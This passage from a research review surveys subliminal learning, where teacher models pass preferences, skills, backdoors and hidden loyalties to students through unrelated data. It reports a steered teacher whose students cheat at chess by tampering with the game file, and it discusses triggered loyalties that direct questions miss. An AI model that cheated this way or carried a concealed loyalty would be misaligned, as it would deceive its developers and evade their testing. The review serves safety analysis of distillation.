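For Trump this comes to about 8.6. By this measure, politicians transferred significantly better than animals, but actors' advantage over animals was not significant. The researchers suggest that models may represent socially loaded targets more distinctly. However, the measure magnifies changes from a low starting point. A rise from 0.06 to 0.6 percent scores 2.3, while a rise from 30 to 60 percent scores only 1.25. Part of the gap between politicians and animals could therefore arise because the control students rarely named particular politicians.

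The effect also depended heavily on the model. It was largest in Qwen, smaller in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, for every kind of trait and for both tasks. The researchers don't know why it was so weak in Ministral.

In Qwen, students whose teachers loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than control students did. This doesn't necessarily mean that the students had come to dislike them. After Qwen was trained on numbers from animal-loving teachers, only about half of its answers named a single animal as requested, down from 99 percent. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) observed that many students answer "Qwen" when asked for their favorite animal but still mention the teacher's animal in replies to everyday questions. They also passed on a love of dogs by using different training settings.

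In the chess task, the teachers continued real opening lines with up to ten more moves. This was meant to resemble real teaching more closely than random numbers do. Preferences still passed to the students, though less strongly than through numbers, and the drop was much larger in Qwen than in Gemma. Noise in the data may explain some of the drop, because the filter checked only the notation, and in early checks even models without a persona rarely produced a fully legal continuation.

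In Qwen, the effect grew as the researchers shortened the numbers from three digits to two and then one, for every animal except the panda. They had expected shorter numbers to leave less room for a hidden signal.

They also looked for the signal in the data. Both the panda-loving teacher and the control teacher favored numbers with consecutive digits, such as 123 and 678, and their distributions had nearly the same peaks. A simple classifier for telling the two apart scored an AUC of 0.53. Given one sequence from each teacher, it would pick out the panda-loving teacher's 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

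A single sequence therefore provides almost no evidence, but the student trains on 10,000. If the classifier's small edge is real, averaging its results over the whole dataset could still make that edge clear, just as a few hundred answers were enough to reveal the invented teacher's leaning toward Riga. A stronger classifier might do better.

### How much depends on the training settings

Van der Weijden and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the rest fixed. A setting called the rank determines the size of that set. Nief and colleagues argued in June 2026 that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, preferences passed best at intermediate ranks and not at all when they trained all the model's weights. If they are right, unrelated text poses little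 risk to a state that trains all the weights of its national model.

They also found that the effect depends on the system prompt. They used Qwen's standard system prompt while training students on numbers generated by a model with a preference for wolves. At one rank, the students named wolves in 50.4 percent of answers with that prompt and 12.9 percent without it, compared with 8.9 percent for the original model. A state that deploys its model under a different prompt from the one used in training might therefore see less of an inherited preference, and a tester who doesn't use the training prompt might miss it.

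Feng and colleagues dispute the claim about LoRA. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) for every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, the lowest ranks passed on preferences best. With 25,800 number sequences from a model that favored cats, a rank-1 student named cats in 87 percent of answers, compared with 3 percent for a student with all its weights trained. But with 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also produced strong transfer. Repeating a small dataset many times did not have the same effect as adding new sequences.

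Half a million examples is a realistic amount for a developer, since DeepSeek used more than that to distill R1, though its students had different base models from R1. The high percentages are less realistic, because Feng and colleagues report results at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference in each student. Developers more often choose the learning rate that lets a model best predict text held back from training. When the researchers did that, cat and dolphin preferences still passed at low ranks, but owl and dog preferences hardly passed at any rank.

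Whether a trait transfers can also depend on the training settings. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that preferences for rabbits and frogs did not reach the student. Feng and colleagues transferred both preferences at rank 1 with a tuned learning rate, though a preference for leopards still did not transfer.

How the teacher gets its trait also affects transfer. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) saw meaningful transfer from prompted teachers in only one of four models. Transfer was more reliable when they replaced the prompt with a steering vector, a direction that shifts a model's behavior toward a trait when added to its internal activations. Blank and colleagues propose that students of prompted teachers learn such a vector from the teachers' outputs.

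### Skills and cheating

A one-line prompt can make a model say that it loves owls. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., October 2026) tested traits that are harder to produce, including a backdoor that triggers replies in French. The table gives the results for two skills and one kind of misconduct, cheating. Teacher and student always had the same base model, which was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for the skills and Qwen3.6-27B for cheating.

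| Trait and measure | Unrelated training data | Student learned from | Original model | Control student | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters, accuracy | 11,000 answers to everyday instructions | Text | 27.3% | 26.6% | 44.1% | 97.6% |
| The same, training only the attention layers | 11,000 answers to everyday instructions | Text | 27.3% | – | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Imitating a random network, R² | 250,000 word lists and 10,000 answers | Probabilities | Almost no valid answers | – | 0.38 | 0.92 |
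| The same | The same | Text | Almost no valid answers | – | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| Cheating at chess, share of games with an attempt | 100,000 number sequences | Probabilities | 10.9% | At most 7.3% | 58.3% | Nearly all |

In the counting task, the model has to count how often a given letter occurs in a list of 11 to 13 mostly obscure words. The researchers trained the teacher on 39,600 such questions, had it answer everyday instructions, and removed all exchanges containing words related to spelling or letter counting. Students trained on the remaining text became much better at counting letters. The control student did not improve, so training on everyday instructions cannot explain the gain. The best system prompt the researchers tried raised the original model's accuracy only to 29.8 percent.

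The higher score, 59.8 percent, came from limiting LoRA in both teacher and student to the attention layers, which move information between tokens. A distiller could do this to its own student but cannot control how a foreign developer trained the teacher, so 44.1 percent is the more relevant figure. When Feng and colleagues repeated the counting experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, students with all their weights trained also improved, though their gain over the controls was about half that of the LoRA students. This is consistent with the experiment in which Mansurov and colleagues passed on an exam skill through everyday answers.

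The random network tests whether a student can learn something entirely new. It is a small neural network with random weights that turns four numbers into four others, so no language model could have encountered it before. R² measures how much of the variation in the correct answers a model's predictions capture. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always giving the average answer. Students that learned from probabilities scored 0.38, compared with 0.27 for a simple linear formula. Students that learned from text scored 0, though they had learned the answer format.

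Even with probabilities, the evidence for this new skill is weak. The 0.38 came from the best of three random networks. For the other two, the students scored 0.21 and 0.25, both slightly below the linear formula's scores.

The cheating experiment most closely resembles misconduct in actual use. A model plays against a chess engine that it can beat only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the file that stores the board. The researchers searched for a steering vector that made the teacher cheat, and the steered teacher won 90.6 percent of its games. It then wrote number sequences, and three students learned from the probabilities it assigned to the tokens in those sequences. The students tried to cheat in 62.5, 62.5 and 50.0 percent of games and won 43.2 percent on average. With only 64 games per student, each rate could be off by several points, but that error is small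 compared with the gap between the students and the controls.

Only the random-network task has been shown to need the teacher's probabilities. For cheating, Dubiński and colleagues report no students trained on text alone, so it is unknown whether text is enough. If probabilities are needed, a distiller might still not need the teacher's weights, because the students saw probabilities for at most 32 tokens at each position. OpenAI's interface has offered twenty, but the researchers did not test whether that would be enough.

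### Related traits can gain more than the teacher's own

Most of these experiments check whether the student acquired the exact trait that the researchers gave the teacher. Zhao and Zhong instead measured how each teacher affected a whole set of possible answers. For a teacher with trait z and a possible answer z′, they computed

SL(z, z′) = average over questions q of log [ p_after(z′ | q) / p_before(z′ | q) ]

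where the probabilities are the student's before and after training. They did this for cities, animals and colors, with 30 traits in each category, using five models and several kinds of data, including numbers, math solutions and code. Some students learned from text and others from probabilities, but all had the same base model as their teacher.

In 75.3 percent of cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. The gains clustered among similar traits: a teacher that favored emerald, for example, could raise green more than emerald. In one run with a teacher that favored vermilion, the student's probabilities for four shades of red rose together at first. By the end, the student was more than 50,000 times as likely as the control student to name red, but only about 1.2 times as likely to name vermilion.

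This suggests another reason why preferences for some animals seemed not to transfer. Van der Weijden and colleagues counted only the target animal, so if a dog-loving teacher's student came to prefer wolves, it would have counted as a failure. Nief and colleagues similarly found that students of wolf-loving teachers often named the wolverine.

A real foreign model has many leanings at once, and a student may inherit some and lose others. Zhao and Zhong used prompts to give teachers two favorite colors. When the two prompts shifted the model's activations in opposing directions, the student favored one color more than the control and the other less in 58 percent of cases. When the shifts were similar, this happened in 22 percent. A tester who knows what a teacher favors should also ask about closely related things. Nobody has mapped these relationships for politicians, parties or countries.

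### What this means for political loyalty

A student that names Trump as its favorite politician has learned something about Trump, but not necessarily to support him. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers that loved a thing with teachers that hated it. Teachers and students shared the base model Qwen3-VL-8B, and the experiment used 100,000 number sequences per teacher. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-hating teacher named cats in 39 percent of answers, compared with 42 percent for students of the cat-loving teacher and 8 percent for the original model. The students had mostly picked up cats as a topic rather than the teacher's attitude to them.

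For other traits, the teacher's attitude made a difference. Students of a teacher that loved crimson named it as their favorite in 65 percent of answers, compared with 3 percent for students of a teacher that hated it. The figures for owls were 9 and 0 percent. An attitude can therefore pass through numbers, but a student that often names something as its favorite has not necessarily acquired a liking for it. Van der Weijden and colleagues did not test a teacher that hated Trump, so their result could reflect support for him, preoccupation with him, or both.

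Even real support for Trump would not amount to loyalty. The replication did not measure whether students slanted advice on trade or elections, or acted in his interest when given a task. The preference is also barely hidden, since one direct question exposes a student that names him in 78 percent of answers. A question about favorites would probably not reveal a loyalty with a narrow trigger, such as the one Lamerton and Roger built.

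A low score doesn't rule out a preference either, because one-word answers can miss one that shows up elsewhere. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend also counting mentions of the target in replies to requests such as "Tell me a short story." For a political trait, the equivalent would be to give the student and a control student ordinary policy questions and tasks, and compare which side their answers favor.

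The cheating result is more worrying for loyalty than answers to questions about a model's favorites, because it concerns what a model does with a task. But the original model already tried to cheat in about one game in nine, so the training strengthened an existing tendency. Dubiński and colleagues give secret loyalties as one reason for their work, but they used chess and other stand-ins because such loyalties are hard to bring out and measure reliably. Their experiments therefore did not test whether a political loyalty can pass through unrelated data.

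## Why unrelated data can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues attribute subliminal learning to the teacher and student starting as the same model. Training such a student to match the teacher on any input also tends to move it toward the teacher in general, including on inputs absent from training. Other researchers have since investigated which parts of the text carry the trait and what the student learns from them. They disagree on several points, including whether the effect depends on a particular training method.

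### The shared starting point

Let θ be the base model's parameters. The student starts at θ, and the teacher's training added a small change D, giving it parameters θ + D. For any training input, the Jacobian J gives the rate at which each output changes with each parameter. To a first approximation, the teacher's output on that input differs from the student's by JD.

Now train the student to reduce half the squared difference between the two outputs. One step of gradient descent, the basic training method, with learning rate η changes the student's parameters by

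Δ = η JᵀJD

The inner product of this step with D measures whether the student moves toward the teacher:

D · Δ = η DᵀJᵀJD = η ‖JD‖²

Because a squared length cannot be negative, a small step never moves the student against the teacher's direction, whatever the input. It makes progress in that direction whenever the teacher and the base model disagree on that input.

Suppose the teacher acquired the trait through a small gradient step that raised some trait score, such as the log-probability of answering "owl". D then points in the direction in which that score rises fastest. Any small movement with a positive inner product with D also raises the score, so the student gains some of the teacher's preference from an input that has nothing to do with owls.

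In an example with two parameters and one output, the teacher and student both start at (0, 0), and the trait score is the first parameter. The teacher's training raised that parameter by one, so D = (1, 0). The Jacobian on the unrelated input is (1, 2), so the teacher's output is 1 higher than the student's. The student's first step is proportional to (1, 2), and repeated steps take it to (0.2, 0.4), where its output matches the teacher's. The student closed most of the gap with the second parameter, which has no effect on the trait, but it still gained a fifth of the teacher's trait.

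Now give the same task to a student with a different base model, whose Jacobian on this input is (−1, 2):

| | Same base as the teacher | Different base |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| Gap to the teacher's output before training | 1 | 1 |
| Direction of the first step | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| Parameters after training | (0.2, 0.4) | (−0.2, 0.4) |
| Gap after training | 0 | 0 |
| Change in trait score | +0.2 | −0.2 |

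Both students fit the teacher's output perfectly, but the second one's trait score falls. A different base model removes the guarantee against such a fall, though the score might still have risen on another input.

More varied data can give the first student the whole trait. If a second input has the Jacobian (2, −1) and the teacher's output on it is 2 higher, the only parameters that fit both outputs are the teacher's own, (1, 0). A real model has billions of parameters and would need far more inputs, but the example is consistent with Feng and colleagues' finding that new number sequences increase transfer more than repeated ones do.

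Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small image network, and Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment. The network has ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognize handwritten digits through the first ten. A student with the same starting weights learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It could then classify digits, although its training included no images of them. The student trained on the teacher's exact output values, as in logit distillation.

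### From one step to a full training run

The argument changes little for language models, which don't train on squared error. With the logit loss from the first section, the squared length becomes the variance of D's changes to the token scores, with each token weighted by the student's current probability for it. Like a squared length, this variance can't be negative.

Sampled text is harder to deal with, because a single reply may happen to be one that the trait made less likely. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measure this with a preference gap. For a user's prompt p and a reply r, it is

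G(p, r) = log P(r | p, biased system prompt) − average of log P(r | p, neutral system prompt)

If a number sequence is 1.35 times as likely with the owl prompt as without it, its gap is about 0.3. Individual gaps can be negative, but the average over text sampled from the biased teacher is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. Text from the teacher therefore favors the trait on average.

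The argument extends to many training steps by splitting each update into a part proportional to the gap and a residual. The multiplier on the first part is never negative, for the same reason as above. The student drifts toward the trait if the first parts add up to more than the residuals. This condition nearly restates the result, so experiments are needed to show whether it holds in a real training run.

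Liu and colleagues tested this in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with owl preferences and malicious answers as traits. The students trained on number text from teachers with the same base model. For single examples, the gap barely predicted the effect of one update, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. They then sorted the examples into ten groups by gap and trained one student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation between a group's average gap and its student's drift was between 0.77 and 0.85. Part of the increase comes from comparing ten averages instead of 1,000 noisy examples, but the result is still consistent with a very weak signal building up over training.

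In Qwen, students trained on examples with larger gaps showed more of the trait in their answers. In Llama, only the group with the largest gaps showed clearly more of the owl trait, and the rate of malicious answers hardly differed between groups.

The shared-start argument also doesn't establish how large the effect is. Even a gain of one part in a million would be consistent with it, so it cannot explain why preferences pass easily through numbers in Qwen but hardly at all in Ministral.

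It also covers the teacher's change only as a whole. Suppose the teacher's training had changed both parameters in the example, so that D = (1, 2). An input with the Jacobian (−1, 2) moves the student along (−1, 2). This direction has a positive inner product with D, so the student moves toward the teacher overall, but its first parameter falls even though the teacher's rose. A foreign model differs from its base in many ways, so a student could become more like it in general and still lose a particular leaning. This may have happened in the color experiments by Zhao and Zhong, in which students gained one of a teacher's two favorite colors and lost the other.

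### Which tokens carry the signal

In 2025 Zur and colleagues proposed that the link between numbers and animals lies in the model's vocabulary. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing one internal vector with a separate vector for that token. The vocabulary contains far more tokens than the internal vector has dimensions, a limit known as the softmax bottleneck, so the model cannot raise one token's score without also changing others. Zur and colleagues call this token entanglement, and Nief and colleagues illustrate it with "owl" and "087", where raising the probability of either also raises the other's. An owl-loving teacher would then write 087 more often, and a student that learned to write 087 would become more likely to answer "owl".

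The main evidence against this explanation comes from Schrodi and colleagues (2026), who, according to Blank and colleagues, left the entangled tokens out of the training data and found that students still acquired the preference. Blank and colleagues add that a student of a cat-loving teacher never names the cat as its least favorite animal, although a general boost to the word "cat" should make that answer more likely too. This second objection may not apply to every model. In the experiment by Amjith and colleagues, students of a cat-hating teacher often named cats as the animal they loved, which looks more like a boost to the word.

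Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the signal to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would continue the same text differently. If an owl-loving teacher would write 7 where a cat-loving teacher would write 3, and they agree everywhere else, only that digit distinguishes their outputs. Nief and colleagues report that subliminal learning disappeared when Schrodi and colleagues excluded these tokens from the loss. This result doesn't explain why learning a digit should change an answer about animals.

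Divergence tokens may explain why the teacher's sampling settings matter. Nief and colleagues found that a preference for cats passed best when the teacher always wrote its most likely token, while a preference for eagles passed better with more random sampling. They suggest that the difference depends on how confident the teacher is at the divergence tokens. If a preference changes which token is most likely, always writing that token makes the preference show every time. The same setting hid the invented teacher's leaning toward Riga because the leaning didn't change its most likely answer.

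The signal can also be simpler than a choice of digit in a particular context. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether the frequency of each number is enough. They used small base models without chat training, from the Pythia and OLMo families, and proceeded as follows:

1. They fine-tuned a teacher to prefer an animal and had it write 10,000 number sequences.
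2. They counted how often each number came first in those sequences.
3. They took sequences written by the original model, which lacked the preference, and replaced every number with a random draw at the teacher's frequencies.
4. They trained a student with the same base model on the result.

In the new text, no number depended on the prompt or on the numbers around it. Across four preferences and three versions of Pythia-160M, this text still produced 40 to 92 percent of the transfer that the teacher's real sequences had. In four one-billion-parameter OLMo models, tested with a preference for elephants, it produced only 5 to 36 percent. Related tests on chat models by Cloud and colleagues and by Schrodi and colleagues had also removed most of the effect. Number frequencies can therefore carry much of a preference in some models, while in others most of the signal depends on the prompt and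 the surrounding numbers.

A student that learns from the teacher's probabilities can pick up a trait more directly. Tang and colleagues also used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the training text. The teacher preferred bears and, like the student, came from Pythia-160M. Bear-related words were among its ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as in the original model. When the researchers removed 43 animal-name tokens from the loss, transfer fell sharply but did not stop. Much of the preference had therefore reached the student through the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names that neither model had written.

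### Steering vectors

Blank and colleagues argue that the student learns a steering vector. They compared a model's internal activations with and without the system prompt that turned it into a teacher. The average difference is the teacher vector. The student vector is the shift that training caused in the student's activations on the same inputs. The two vectors pointed in increasingly similar directions as training went on. For students whose teacher lacked the preference, the similarity stayed at about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

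A similar direction could be a side effect, so the researchers added and removed the vectors to test this. Each student started from the same base model as its teacher, either Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma-3-4B, and was trained on text made up of numbers.

| What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|
| Removed the teacher vector while the prompted teacher wrote the numbers | Students acquired almost none of the preference |
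| Added the teacher vector to a model without the system prompt and used its numbers | Students acquired the preference |
| Undid the trained student's shift along the student vector | More than half of the preference disappeared |
| Added the student vector to the original model without any training | The model showed the preference |

In this account, numbers can carry a love of cats because adding a vector to a model's activations changes everything the model writes. Some changes are easy to recognize, such as more talk of cats, while others are specific to that model, such as slightly different digits. Filtering removes the recognizable changes but leaves the different digits. A student with the same internals can reproduce those digits by learning the vector, which also makes it talk about cats. Students also learned random vectors with no recognizable meaning, and their activations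 shifted in the right direction, but they acquired no trait.

The vector accounts for only part of the trait. In Qwen, adding the student vector to the original model produced a weaker preference for cats than training did, and removing it from the student left some of the preference in place.

If the account is right, a preference should transfer only if its vector can produce that preference. Blank and colleagues tested this with 16 animals. In Qwen, the better a vector steered the original model, the more strongly the student tended to acquire the preference (rank correlation 0.75). The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the original model, and none of those preferences transferred.

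Two later results weaken this prediction. Feng and colleagues did transfer preferences for rabbits and frogs using different training settings, so a vector that fails to steer does not rule out transfer. Tang and colleagues found a similar correlation in Pythia, but they could no longer detect it after accounting for how strongly each teacher preferred its animal, so a vector that steers well may simply be a sign of a strongly biased teacher.

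The strength of a teacher's preference only partly predicts how much of it a student will pick up. In on-policy experiments, Tang and colleagues trained teachers on invented documents that described bears as people's favorite animal. The teachers became about equally biased whether this statement came at the beginning or the end of each document, but those trained with it at the beginning passed on much less of the bias. First-person statements made the teacher's preference stronger but the transfer weaker. A state that measures a foreign model's opinions before distilling it would therefore get only a rough idea of how strongly the model passes them on.

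Nief and colleagues looked for where the learned change acts. They trained their Qwen students under the standard system prompt, which names the model. Most of the students' preference for cats and eagles remained when the researchers switched on the LoRA weights only at the word "Qwen", but the preference disappeared when they switched on the weights everywhere except at that word. This helps explain why a student can lose its preference under a different system prompt, since the words that activate it are missing.

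The name used in the prompt also has large effects that none of these accounts predicts. When Nief and colleagues replaced "Qwen" with "Claude" in the prompt for both training and testing, the highest rate for wolves rose from 50.4 to 75.8 percent of answers, while the highest rate for cats fell from 39.0 to 2.6 percent.

### Log-linearity

Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) explain the effect through the probabilities a model assigns to whole replies. Their idea, log-linearity, is that a system prompt changes the log-probability of replies in a simple, regular way. Liu and colleagues write it as

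log P(r | s, p) ≈ ψ(s) · φ(p, r)

where ψ(s) is a short list of numbers that describes the system prompt s, and φ(p, r) is a list of the same length that describes the user's prompt and the reply. The preference gap of a reply is then the difference between ψ for the biased and the neutral system prompt, multiplied by φ.

Training on replies with positive gaps moves the student's ψ toward that of the biased prompt. The probability of every reply to every question depends on this same ψ, so a student that has learned to write the owl-lover's numbers also becomes more likely to answer "owl".

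To test the approximation, Liu and colleagues recorded the log-probabilities of many number sequences under many system prompts. Lists of three numbers reproduced at least 99.3 percent of the variation in all eight combinations of model and trait. That figure overstates the fit, because some sequences are more likely than others under any prompt. After the researchers subtracted this shared pattern, three numbers reproduced 72.5 to 90.3 percent of the variation, and five reproduced 84.9 to 95.1 percent. The formula is a good approximation, but it misses some of a system prompt's effect.

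If log-linearity is right, a trait can also pass through text that the teacher did not write. Feng and colleagues describe how Aden-Ali and colleagues tested this, in a method called logit-linear selection. They start from an existing dataset in which each prompt p has a preferred reply r⁺ and a rejected reply r⁻. The teacher, with probabilities π, scores each pair by how far a system prompt s shifts it toward the preferred reply:

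w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)]

Suppose the teacher assigns the preferred reply twice the probability of the rejected one by default, and three times the probability when told to love owls. The pair's score is then log 3 − log 2, or about 0.41. The student trains only on the highest-scoring pairs, learning to favor the preferred reply in each, and can develop a preference for owls. Feng and colleagues reproduced this with OLMo-2-1B as both teacher and student, although the preference barely transferred with some datasets and settings.

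A foreign model can therefore influence a student by choosing its training data as well as by writing it. This is relevant to Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers. It is uncertain whether a leaning would pass through such grades, because Claude and DeepSeek's models are built on different base models, while Feng and colleagues used the same model to choose the data and to learn from it.

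### Whether one vector is enough for a skill

A steering vector shifts the model's activations in the same way whatever the question is. This could be enough to give the model a favorite animal, which is the same in every conversation. A skill such as counting letters requires an answer that depends on the input, so it is a harder test of the steering-vector explanation.

Dubiński and colleagues ran this test with their two skills, letter counting and the random network, again with the same base model for teacher and student. They trained a vector directly on correct examples of each task instead of extracting one from the student. This gave the vector an advantage, because the student was trained only on unrelated text. They then compared the vector and the student on familiar inputs and on inputs of a new kind.

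| Task and test inputs | Measure | Student learned from | Steering vector | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network, whole numbers as in the teacher's training | R² | Probabilities | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Random network, numbers halfway between those | R² | Probabilities | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Random network, numbers written as English words | R² | Probabilities | −0.13 | 0.16 |
| Letter counting, answers from 0 to 10 | Accuracy | Text | 48.8% | 59.8% |
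| Letter counting, answers from 11 to 15 | Accuracy | Text | 0.0% | 11.1% |

The vector matched the student on familiar inputs to the random network but generalized worse. When numbers were written as words, it did worse than always giving the average answer. For letter counting, the table shows the student with LoRA limited to the attention layers. The vector beat the other student, which scored 44.1 percent on the familiar range.

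The experiment rules out only a narrow kind of vector. Dubiński and colleagues added the vector at a single layer and only at the last token of the prompt, while Blank and colleagues applied one at many positions or layers in several of their tests. A broader intervention might have worked better. Still, the result makes it unlikely that students learn skills as one constant shift.

A skill may still require only a small change to the weights. Feng and colleagues trained a letter-counting teacher from Qwen2.5-7B, then kept only the two strongest directions of weight change in each part of the network. The teacher retained most of its improvement. A skill needs an effect that varies with the input, and even a single direction of weight change can provide one, unlike a steering vector.

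### The dispute over optimizers and LoRA

Developers generally train language models with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam is an optimizer that gives each parameter its own step size and takes smaller steps where gradients have been large. Blank and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning in language models needs an optimizer of this kind. Plain gradient descent reduced the training loss about as much as Adam did but did not pass on the preference. They traced the failure to a small share of LoRA parameters with very large gradients, which drown out the weak signal along the teacher vector. The preference passed again when they froze the tenth of the parameters for which Adam takes the smallest steps and used a single step size for the rest.

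This finding is hard to reconcile with the shared-start argument, which holds for plain gradient descent but not for Adam. Take J = (3, 1) and D = (1, −2), so that JD = 1. A plain gradient step is proportional to (3, 1), so its inner product with D is positive, as the argument requires. Adam's first step changes every parameter by about the same amount, so it is roughly proportional to (1, 1), and its inner product with D is negative. If Blank and colleagues were right, subliminal learning in language models would depend on an optimizer for which the guarantee fails.

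Other experiments contradict them. Nief and colleagues report about as much transfer with plain gradient descent as with Adam, though Blank and colleagues tried the same settings and could not reproduce the result. Feng and colleagues found that the outcome depends on the amount of data. They trained rank-8 students of a cat-loving teacher for the same number of steps on either 100,000 different number sequences or 10,000 sequences repeated 30 times. With Adam, the students picked up the preference from both datasets, but with plain gradient descent they picked it up only from the 100,000 different sequences. Plain gradient descent also needed a learning rate of 3, compared with 0.0002 for Adam, so a researcher who tried only ordinary learning rates would have missed the effect.

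As the previous section described, Feng and colleagues also passed on preferences without LoRA, by training all of a student's weights on 500,000 sequences. Tang and colleagues used neither LoRA nor Adam. They trained all the weights of Pythia-160M with plain gradient descent, and the student still acquired the preference. All these students learned from text and shared a base model with their teacher. For simple preferences, Adam and LoRA make transfer easier, but neither is necessary.

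Feng and colleagues suggest that transfer is strongest when training favors simple solutions. A student can reproduce the teacher's numbers by memorizing them, or it can make one small change that produces similar numbers and also produces the preference. Discouraging memorization should therefore increase transfer. In their test, a rank-128 student trained on 10,000 sequences named cats in 0 percent of answers. The same kind of student named cats in about 80 percent when training included a penalty on large weights, which developers often use to keep fine-tuning from changing a model too much.

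The students' weights support this explanation. One rank-2 student named owls in 98 percent of its answers, and still did when Feng and colleagues kept only the strongest direction of change in each part of the network. Another student, with all its weights trained on a million sequences, named owls in 86 percent of its answers, but its change was spread over many directions. Keeping only the strongest direction in each part cut the figure to 2 percent, or to 52 percent when the researchers scaled those directions up to the size of the full change. A simple change thus makes transfer easier, but a student can also acquire a preference through a complicated one.

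Students needed many different examples both with plain gradient descent and when all their weights were trained, but that need may arise mainly when they learn from text rather than from the teacher's probabilities. When Tang and colleagues gave students those probabilities in on-policy distillation, a few hundred different texts, each used many times, produced about 90 percent as much transfer as 20,000 did.

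## When teacher and student have different base models

All six Chinese firms in the September advisory pretrain their own base models, so their students share no weights with Claude or GPT. The argument that a student drifts toward its teacher on any input applies only when both start from the same weights. Early experiments suggested that traits don't pass between models with different starting weights, but experiments from 2026 show that some do. The effect is faint when the student trains on numbers, but sometimes strong when it trains on ordinary language or the teacher's probabilities.

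### Experiments in which nothing passed

Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, according to Dubiński and colleagues, who then got the same result with letter counting. They trained Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B on the text of answers to everyday instructions from a teacher that was built on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and had learned to count letters. The Nemotron student answered 9.5 percent of the counting questions correctly, compared with 9.8 percent before training and 9.3 percent for a control student. A Qwen student trained on similar text had gained 16.8 points. With 3,300 test questions, random error could hide a gain of one or two points, but not one of 16.8.

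Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training on counting questions raised its accuracy to 80.9 percent. But it had no existing ability for the teacher's text to strengthen. The correct answers were spread evenly from 0 to 10, so guessing would score about 9 percent, whereas the Qwen model started at 27.3 percent. Nemotron's lack of initial ability probably doesn't explain the whole failure, because when Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B as the base of both teacher and student, the original model also scored only 10 percent, and the student still improved.

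Likewise, a smaller Qwen model acquired the exam skill that Mansurov and colleagues studied, but the Gemma students barely did. A student can therefore acquire a skill from a teacher with a different base model if the two models are closely related.

Blank and colleagues looked for the reason without training any students across models. They extracted steering vectors for ten traits, four animals and six emotions, from Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. They then checked whether adding a model's own vector for a trait helped it predict text written by a model with that trait. If L is the model's average loss per token without the vector and L′ its loss with the vector, the benefit is

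(L − L′) / L

A positive value means that the vector made the text easier to predict, so training on that text would tend to push the student toward the vector. The vectors did this most reliably for text from the model they came from. OLMo's vectors made Qwen's numbers harder to predict. Training an OLMo student on numbers from a cat-loving Qwen teacher would therefore probably not push it toward OLMo's own vector for loving cats.

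The vectors did help in every combination of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Think, two models from the same family. K2 Think and its teacher are related in the same way, so this test gives K2 Think's developers no reason to expect protection. The test is more encouraging for a laboratory with its own base model, but it measures prediction rather than what a student acquires.

### How much of the base model has to match

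Base models can differ in their initialization (the random weights before pretraining), pretraining text, the order of that text, size and architecture. Tang and colleagues varied these one or two at a time in the Pythia and OLMo families. As in their test of number frequencies, the students trained on number text generated by teachers that preferred a particular animal. The researchers measured the probability that a student would continue phrases such as "My favorite animal is the" with the teacher's animal. In the smallest models, with 160 million parameters, this probability started between 0.1 and 1.2 percent.

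The Pythia collection includes versions that are supposed to differ only in initialization, but Tang and colleagues found that the released models all had the same initial weights, so they had to retrain two models themselves. Anyone who had used the released versions to test whether initialization matters would have compared models that started out identical.

Most students whose base model differs from the teacher's hardly change, so an average could miss a rare effect. Tang and colleagues therefore counted exceedances, which are students that give the target animal a higher probability than every control student does. For example, if the highest probability any control gives "dog" is 1.3 percent, a student at 1.4 percent counts. To see how many exceedances chance would produce, they shuffled the labels "student" and "control" within comparable groups 20,000 times and recounted each time.

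The table shows their results for students that learned from text. Gains are in percentage points over the matching control student.

| Teacher's and student's base models | Share of runs that were exceedances | Median gain among exceedances | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
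| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, same initialization, different pretraining text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo, different initialization, same pretraining text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

In every row, far more students exceeded all controls than chance would produce. Between Pythia and OLMo, for example, 774 students did, while 95 percent of the shuffles gave 229 or fewer. A preference can therefore pass through numbers even when teacher and student have different base models.

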